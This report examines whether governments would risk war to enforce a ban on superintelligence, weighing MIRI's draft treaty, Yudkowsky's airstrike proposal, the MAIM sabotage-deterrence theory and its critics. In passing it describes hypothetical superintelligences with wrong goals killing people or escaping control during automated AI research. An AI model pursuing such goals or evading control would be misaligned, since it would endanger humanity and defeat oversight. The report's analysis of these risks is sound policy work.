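# Would states risk war to enforce a ban on advanced AI?

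## What enforcing an AI ban by force would mean

In debates about advanced AI, enforcement by force means using military attack or destructive covert action to stop a state from building AI that an international ban forbids. Such bans would usually target superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. Under the proposals, governments would agree not to build superintelligence, inspect one another for violations, and stop any violator. No such ban exists, so the evidence on how governments would behave is indirect. It comes from the history of other weapons, theories about threats between states, and published plans.

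Suppose that some years after a ban comes into force, inspectors report that a signatory with nuclear weapons is training an AI model far above the agreed limit in a large data centre. Its government says the site only runs older models for hospitals and banks, and refuses to let the inspectors return. The other signatories protest and then impose sanctions. Six months later, the data centre is using as much electricity as before. Their intelligence agencies think the training run will finish before the end of the year, though they disagree about how capable the resulting system will be. The other governments can now let the run finish or destroy the data centre.

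Enforcing a ban by force raises three questions: whether any of the enforcing states would order an attack, whether the violator's leaders expected one when they started, and what would follow an attack. The answers depend on each other. The main purpose of threatening an attack is to keep the training run from starting, and even a bluff would do that if the violator believed it. If the violator starts the run because it doesn't believe the threat, the enforcers must fight or back down. Leaders on both sides will also have guessed beforehand how large a war a strike would bring, and those guesses shape what they threaten and what they believe.

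### The target

American officials now use "superintelligence" loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole technology. An "SI dialogue" with China, in a US official's usage, means talks about AI in general.

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence in the strict sense. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, and argues for braking early. A bill before the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, takes a similar approach. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower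 humanity. It would also pause work on any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that officials would adjust every year, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports. Inspectors can check a limit like this, but the run in the case above could breach it and still be a long way from superintelligence. The enforcers would then be weighing war over a breach of a numerical limit, based on a forecast of where further breaches would lead.

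If such limits work, it is because of compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Scher points out that one H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, uses about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore needs as much electricity as a fair-sized town. Companies also tend to announce the large data centres they build. These sites are hard to hide and, as fixed buildings full of expensive machines, easy to target, but small ones are harder to find. The draft treaty that Scher describes would require owners to declare anything above eight H100s or their equivalent, about $200,000 to $300,000 worth of equipment, and he concedes that undeclared stocks of that size would be difficult to find.

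### Strikes and threats

Strategists distinguish two kinds of first strike. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may arise later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time. A preemptive strike aims to forestall an attack that the striker believes is about to happen, which is how Israel justified destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. Bombing the data centre in the opening case would be preventive on almost any reading. But international lawyers accept preemption much more readily than prevention, so the enforcers might still call the strike preemptive, arguing that the run was weeks away from producing a system that nobody could control.

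Deterrence means keeping another state from acting by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by denial means convincing the state that the act will fail. For example, a government has little reason to begin training an AI system if it is sure its data centre will be destroyed before training ends. Deterrence by punishment means convincing the state that it will be punished for the act even if it succeeds, for example by a trade embargo on any country that completes a forbidden training run.

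Once the run has started, deterrence has failed and the enforcers are attempting compellence, the use of threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. In 1962 President Kennedy used a naval blockade of Cuba, and the threat of stronger action, to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the state has to back down in public and cannot claim that it never meant to act. The violator's denial helps a little, because a government that never admitted to the run can end it quietly without admitting defeat. But the enforcers would then want proof that the run had stopped, which would require the inspections the government has just refused.

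Everything so far depends on credibility, the target's estimate of how likely a threat is to be carried out. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, raised the classic doubt in 1961 when he asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. He accepted that America had the weapons but questioned whether any president would use them to defend another country when the retaliation would fall on American cities.

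Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone chose it. In the summer of 1914, a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in most of Europe's great powers within about a week of the first declaration of war. If a state sent bombers to enforce an AI ban, the first step in escalation might be a missile fired at the airbase the bombers came from.

### From protest to airstrike

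Governments can try several other measures before they use military force. They can protest, first in private, and demand more inspections. Scher's model for closer inspection is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency increased its monitoring of Iranian sites. Governments can then impose economic sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. UN Security Council resolutions require every member state to apply all three to North Korea. Scher thinks most countries broadly comply, though he also showed a map of those that had not. The Council could not impose such measures on the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France without that country's consent, because each can veto any resolution against itself.

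An export cut-off targets the forbidden activity more directly by denying the violator chips. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. About three factories in the world make the logic dies, the parts that do the calculating, for advanced AI chips, according to an estimate that Scher calls speculative. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. It did so because of rivalry rather than to enforce a ban, but the policy gives some idea of how a cut-off would work. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip that China may still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary,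 said that Chinese orders for it were few because China was building up its own chip industry, which he described as "many years behind". A cut-off thus gives the target a motive to make its own chips, and it doesn't affect chips already installed. In the opening case the data centre is already full, so stopping deliveries would hamper the next run but not the current one.

The next step is to destroy AI infrastructure, which Scher treats as a last resort. Cyber sabotage is the quieter method. His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and that he attributes to the United States and Israel. A kinetic attack uses bombs, missiles or drones, as in the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in the summer of 2025. Scher cites those airstrikes as proof that states will sometimes use force against a dangerous technology, but he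 was speaking only weeks later and said he did not yet know how effective they had been.

These steps take time, though their order seems sensible. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over a nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons. A large training run takes only months, so the violator could finish before the enforcers had gone through every step. If the enforcers skipped steps to act sooner, they would be dropping bombs while their own diplomats were still asking for talks.

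### Weak states and great powers

Scher's examples of coercion are North Korea and Iran, both far weaker than the countries that acted against them. Only North Korea has nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed it since its first nuclear test. Enforcing a ban by force against a nuclear-armed state has little in common with doing so against a state without nuclear weapons.

In one case, great powers enforce the ban against a weak state that has no nuclear weapons, buys its chips abroad, and cannot do them serious harm at home. Export controls alone might be enough to stop it. If they were not, an airstrike would be a grave act, but it would have precedents, and the governments ordering it would not expect retaliation that could destroy one of their cities.

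In the other situation, the violator is itself a great power, with nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, and an economy large enough to bear sanctions and to hurt those who impose them. American writers usually have China in mind, but the violator could as easily be the United States, in which case Beijing would have to decide whether to attack a data centre in Texas. Proof that states will bomb a weak country's weapons programme is little evidence of whether anyone would bomb China's or America's.

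Some cases fall between the two. North Korea is poor and isolated but nuclear-armed. Another mixed case is a data centre that stands in one country and serves customers from another, which the new American chip rules cover. Suppose a Chinese company trained a forbidden model on rented machines in a small state with no nuclear weapons. A strike would hit the small state's territory and China's programme, and the attackers would have to guess which of the two governments would treat it as an act of war.

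### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments are a long way from having a ban to enforce. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills against superintelligence in the United States and Britain, but neither country has passed one. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to back a ban in September 2026, and that it replied that this was not the right approach. The American bill has drawn more attention since the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. It is mainly a domestic measure, with prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals, but it also tells the US government to seek an international agreement on AI safety standards. HK01 (2026), in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, suggests this may imply restrictions on countries that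 keep building outside the agreement, though restrictions of an unstated kind are still far from airstrikes.

President Trump opposes even the agreement. On 19 November, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The September 2026 White House accord he signed with American technology companies is voluntary and doesn't bind any foreign government.

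The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that month produced plans for a line on which each side could alert the other to serious AI incidents, but no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. An alert line would be useful after an accident that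 both sides wanted to contain, but a government hiding a forbidden training run would not want to use it.

According to Bessent, the two presidents also agreed at Shenzhen that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the written statements from the meeting include this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments complied, the understanding would not restrict training AI models.

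Contacts between the two armed forces may matter more in the crisis imagined above. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a working group on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year. These talks might keep a clash from spreading, but they set no limit on AI and no penalty for exceeding one.

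### The four main positions

Some researchers, including MIRI's treaty drafters, hold that leaders who truly believed superintelligence would kill everyone would fight to stop it, since no war could be worse. According to the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in 2025, great powers will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, without needing a treaty. Sceptics reply that no leader would accept the certain, visible harm of war with a nuclear power to stop a breach whose harm is still theoretical, an argument known as the "mere treaty violation" problem. Others think that careful treaty design could make cheating so easy to detect, and so unrewarding, that no government would have to choose between going to war and letting a training run finish.

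## The view that leaders who accept the danger would fight

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who had warned for years that superhuman AI could kill everyone. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and ban large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, with no exemption for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would accept some risk of one to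 stop large training runs.

Many readers saw this as nuclear brinkmanship. On the Effective Altruism Forum, people discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing, and one was alarmed that a prominent member of their community wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes, even on nuclear powers. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept developing advanced AI. It argued that if China or the United States bombed a data centre in the other's territory, war would follow. It added that nuclear weapons already exist, whereas Yudkowsky had invented a monster and was demanding that world leaders fear it as much as he did.

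Other critics reversed the roles and imagined China's president threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States ended its AI research within six months. They argued that Washington would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite further ultimatums. It might also speed up its AI work and move it somewhere bombers could not reach.

Yudkowsky replied over the next two days. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He had spelled out these consequences so that opponents could argue honestly that the treaty wasn't worth them. He also said that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and had meant that governments should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that most treaties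 bind only the states that sign them, and that declaring an intention to bomb a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's attack on Osirak as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

In one reply, Yudkowsky imagined that Britain, the United States and China believe a large training run could kill everyone, while Russia builds a data centre for such a run and threatens nuclear retaliation for any attack. If the allies have decided to strike, he argued, they should say so well in advance so that Russia does not expect them to back down. He added that this would be true even if the allies were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know what they were going to do.

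That is good advice for governments that have already decided to fight, but it gives no reason to think they would decide to. It also doesn't answer Vice's point that a conventional airstrike would start a war. Yudkowsky accepts the risk of war because he thinks the alternative is worse, so his case depends on whether presidents and prime ministers would come to agree with him.

### Why a convinced leader would fight

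Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a fuller case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their first premise is that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning. Developers create an AI through an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to predict how the system will act in a new situation or to give it a chosen goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The people of the country that won the race would then die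 along with everyone else.

The second premise is that leaders can come to see this. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument is not very hard to follow, though they leave open whether leaders will accept it. Some of the people building the technology have voiced the same fear. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2015 called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But he has kept building more powerful AI, so people who accept that the danger exists don't always act on it.

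Third, a leader who accepts the danger will see a forbidden training run in another country as an attack on his own. This would remove the doubt that de Gaulle raised with Kennedy. If an American president believes that the training run will kill everyone in New York anyway, he loses little by risking the city to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from these premises that governments would rarely have to carry out the threat, because most countries would want the ban to hold for their own safety. They point out that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. Any leader who still wanted to build superintelligence would have to reckon with governments whose leaders expected to die if the attempt succeeded.

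### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, turned this argument into a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many to train, so the limit would forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already done. Models that existed before the agreement could be trained further with no more than 10²³ operations.

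Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. Owners would also have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, into declared sites open to inspection. That is twice the limit Scher gave in his earlier talk.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Without the restriction, training runs within the legal limit would become more dangerous every year.

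Moving the chips into known sites would make the ban easier to enforce by force. Scher and colleagues write that concentrated chips are easier to watch and to disable, and that a government expecting to lose them has less reason to cheat. The second effect is deterrence by denial. A government that joined the agreement would also be giving its rivals a list of targets.

Under the draft's definitions, if anyone exceeds the training limits without permission, the other parties are to assume that the aim is superintelligence. In the case that opened this report, the enforcers would need evidence of a training run above the limit, but they would not have to disprove the claim that the data centre served hospitals and banks. That makes a breach easier to prove, but a president deciding whether to risk war would still want to know what the run was likely to produce.

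### Who decides

A government that suspects a breach would first notify the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint could then go to an Executive Council, which could order more monitoring, demand that the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. The council could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include military attack.

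The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. This might work well against a small state. But if one of the two were the suspect, it could veto an inspection of its own data centre, and could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text in the book's supplement, gives the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority can order an inspection, so a great power could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues argue that their two-member council reflects who leads in AI and can act faster because fewer governments have to agree. They also doubt that powerful countries would join an agreement that went against their security interests.

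However, a veto in the Council would not prevent a strike. Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions without a prior vote if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and may punish a party that struck without good reason, but if its usual rule applied, the United States or China could veto a verdict against itself. In a crisis between the two, the draft would therefore provide rules and a vocabulary, but each government would still decide for itself whether to attack.

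### What Article XII allows

The enforcers must first try sanctions and other peaceful measures, except in an emergency. They may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware and its supporting facilities. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively.

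Article XII requires these attacks to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attackers may not use them as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government, and must limit harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements". They must publish a statement naming the activities and assets they are targeting and the conditions under which they will stop. The attacks must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips.

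In return, all parties promise not to treat an attack within these limits as aggression and not to retaliate. This might restrain the violator's allies, who could stay out of the conflict without breaking their word. It is much less likely to restrain the violator, which would already have broken the agreement's central promise and would now be under missile attack.

Countries that never joined would be subject to the same attacks, but in a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how it hopes to make attacking them unnecessary. Members would get access to supervised computing power for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help. Outsiders would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services. The team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no outside country could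 make state-of-the-art chips.

A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, and give North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

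Most arms agreements don't state such threats explicitly. Scher and colleagues do because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what will happen. This also lets them define when force is acceptable and forbid its misuse. Their historical examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which the book's supplement cites as well. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the examples are a poor guide to a conflict between great powers.

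### How sure leaders would have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that governments might believe in the danger less strongly than their argument requires. Suppose a government thought that superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They write that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds, and that some state may well believe those are the odds. They themselves think the odds are far worse, and that building superintelligence with current knowledge would be global suicide.

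Most of the worried experts whom Scher and colleagues cite are closer to the 5 percent gamble than to certain death. Many put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent. Even some readers open to the book's argument doubt its certainty. The reviewer in *Book Review* would put "probably" before "dies" in the title. Another reviewer, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, finished the book more worried but unconvinced.

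Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade governments to agree to a halt. That is plausible, since people accept burdensome precautions against much smaller risks. But attacking a nuclear power requires a stronger belief in the danger than signing a treaty does. As a rough calculation, suppose a president cares only about his country's survival and expects an airstrike to stop the training run for certain. He should order the strike only if it is less likely to start a nuclear war that destroys his country than the run is to kill everyone. If, like Yudkowsky, he is nearly certain that the run would kill everyone, he should strike even when such a war is likely. If he puts the danger from AI at 10 percent, he should strike only when the risk of nuclear war is below 10 percent. If the strike has only an even chance of working, that limit falls to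 about 5 percent.

Yudkowsky clearly thinks extinction would be far worse than a nuclear war with survivors, and a president who agreed would accept more risk of war. But a president who took the danger seriously enough to ban superintelligence could still reasonably decline to bomb China to enforce the ban.

The violator's leaders can do the same calculation. If they put the risk from AI at 5 percent, they may suspect that the enforcers privately do too. The enforcers' threat would then look like a bluff.

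Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition can change what a doubting leader stands to gain. In their example, the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain are all convinced that their own survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and they say plainly that they will act in self-defence. A leader who disagreed about AI probably still wouldn't want to test them. This is a good answer when the doubter is outside the coalition and much weaker than its members, because their air forces could deter him even if he doesn't share their fear of AI.

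This answer is weaker when the doubter is the American or Chinese president, because without either country the coalition loses much of its military strength and a large share of its control over chips. MIRI can reply that both governments will have joined because they were convinced of the danger, but the halt might have to last for decades. The United States elects a president every four years, and a new one might not share his predecessor's fear. A company could also announce that it had learned to control superintelligence, and one government might believe it while the other did not. Both acting in good faith, the first might restart the work while the second prepared to bomb the facilities.

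MIRI's own Technical Governance Team warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but those that had chips and doubted sabotage would work might abandon the agreement and join the race. A government convinced that superintelligence kills its builder would have no reason to race, so the warning makes sense only if some leaders think the winner might survive.

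Leaders could make their belief in the danger more convincing by making sacrifices before any crisis. Under the draft, the United States and China would have to end their companies' largest training runs and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Doing both would show that a government took the danger seriously, even if giving up profits is much easier than risking cities. Neither government is close to doing so. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions as governments become more worried.

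## The view that rivals would sabotage each other without a treaty

A leader might want a rival's superintelligence project stopped even without believing it would kill everyone, because the rival would own the technology if it worked as intended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on that fear and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to wreck its project.

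### Dangerous whether or not it works

If a country built a superintelligence and lost control of it, every other country would be in danger, as MIRI fears. If the country kept control, the superintelligence could speed up all its later weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. At the lower level, the winner might gain a cyberweapon that could ruin another state's power grid and communications but leave its nuclear missiles usable. At the higher level, which they call a strategic monopoly, the winner could find every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down the missiles they fired. Other states could no longer retaliate, so they would survive only as long as the winner allowed.

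They worry most that a country could gain a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the country running the copies would make a decade of progress in a year, and a rival that started a few months behind could soon be years behind.

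Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a recursion run at full speed would probably escape control. But they expect rivalry to make officials reckless, perhaps enough to accept a risk of more than 10 percent to avoid losing the race. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

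MAIM therefore needs less agreement about AI than MIRI's plan does. One government may fear extinction while another fears only American or Chinese supremacy, and both will want to stop the same training run. Each acts to preserve the balance of power, so neither has to go to war just to enforce a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, and they write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

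"Superintelligence Strategy" also criticizes a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. It argues that satellites would spot the site and that China probably wouldn't wait for the project to succeed.

### The ladder

The escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then kinetic attacks. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks will probably be unnecessary because the quieter methods should work.

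They also think defence would be slow and expensive. They argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal. The whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A government planning a bid for dominance would therefore expect to lose its investment before getting anything from it, which is deterrence by denial. In their view, governments only need to recognise the situation they are already in.

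But covert sabotage doesn't fit easily with deterrence. A government that never discovers the sabotage may blame faulty equipment and start again. The attack delays its project, but the government learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. Deterrence requires it to know in advance that an attack is likely, so Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge.

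### Keeping the standoff stable

They propose that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. An attack would then kill fewer people, but that would also make it easier for a leader to order one.

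Inspections would help rivals tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre serving ordinary customers. In the case that opened this report, inspections could settle whether the site really ran old models for hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its owner's secrets. They call this speculative. They also want better cyberweapons, so that leaders have an alternative to missiles. And they want tighter controls on chip smuggling, because a terrorist group with a large stock of chips might not care about threats.

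The most awkward request from Hendrycks and colleagues is that governments leave their own AI projects open to foreign sabotage. They want "formal understandings" against fortifying data centres, which are among a country's most valuable industrial sites. These understandings would be close to a treaty, and their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, takes the opposite approach and proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

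### Where the argument can break

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits MAIM into steps and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia might have more reason to attack than China because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

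In his version, MAIM works only if China expects an American superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's standing as a great power. China must also respond by attacking, the attack must delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. If all this holds, he concludes, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly under threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. Someone could accept their forecast and still reject this advice as too likely to cause a nuclear war.

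Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose its power. A small lead could grow quickly once AI took over AI research, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice. But even a superintelligence might struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal. Dozens of warheads could survive, and the prospect of losing cities might restrain the United States. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not anticipate the danger.

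If China did expect to lose its power, Delaney thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it would attack and cause the six-month delay. The United States could promise not to abuse its advantage, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the advantage. But China would also fear retaliation, and might hope to catch up by copying or stealing American models. If American companies enlarged their training runs gradually, there might also be no obvious moment to act, since no single increase would look worth a war. Delaney thinks the likelihood of an attack falls steeply as the methods become more violent.

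He also puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 percent. American voters care little about dominating the world through AI and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war, and China could offer to restrain its own projects in return. But American hawks might call any concession a surrender. Washington might also assume that Beijing was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

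Multiplied together, these odds give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. They are one researcher's judgements, but even someone who gave each step 80 percent would end up with only about an even chance. Delaney's figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which could mean war or an American project that carries on despite the damage.

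The steps are not fully independent, as he partly acknowledges. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If the United States expects China to attack and expects to back down in response, it may never openly start the race. MAIM would then have worked without any sabotage, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a lack of American interest in superintelligence.

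### Whether losing the project is enough

David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, examined what MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to him and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Abecassis argued that sabotage might be too small a penalty to deter a determined rival. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, while one that continues has some chance of winning the race and, if attacked, loses only the project and the money it has spent since the threat. Without a further penalty, it may as well continue. A commentary from RAND made much the same objection.

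Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that keeps going. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Its refusal to stop or negotiate would also show other states that it was belligerent, and they could then consider "sober next steps". They think no government expecting such a response would race regardless of the consequences. This answer requires the rival to fear punishment and perhaps war, as well as the loss of a data centre, so the saboteurs' willingness to fight matters after all.

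Abecassis also warned that an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the activity most worth deterring, might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would set the limit at an earlier stage and use inspections to check that nobody crossed it. A system of inspected limits, enforced by threats, would look much like the agreement that Abecassis helped to draft. It would also depend on whether rivals could detect a breach in time.

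Abecassis, like Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford, doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. That makes espionage and some sabotage likely, but an agency can prepare an attack for years without its president ever ordering it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive when they answer the complaint that MAIM didn't say exactly what would provoke an attack. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, but the example shows that governments make deliberately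 vague threats and expect them to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to build superintelligence, because a frightened government might attack too early on bad intelligence even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM's proposals are supposed to reduce that risk by giving governments smaller steps to take first. But a leader who had publicly described the next step would find it harder not to take it.

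### The idea in Washington

American policy analysts now openly discuss such attacks, usually with China as the target. They often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks and is a lower bar than superintelligence. In December 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, described a debate that ranged from a Manhattan Project for AGI to preemptive military action to stop anyone from building it.

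CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) followed on 27 August. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme. None of his nine recommendations is to attack China. The closest is that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

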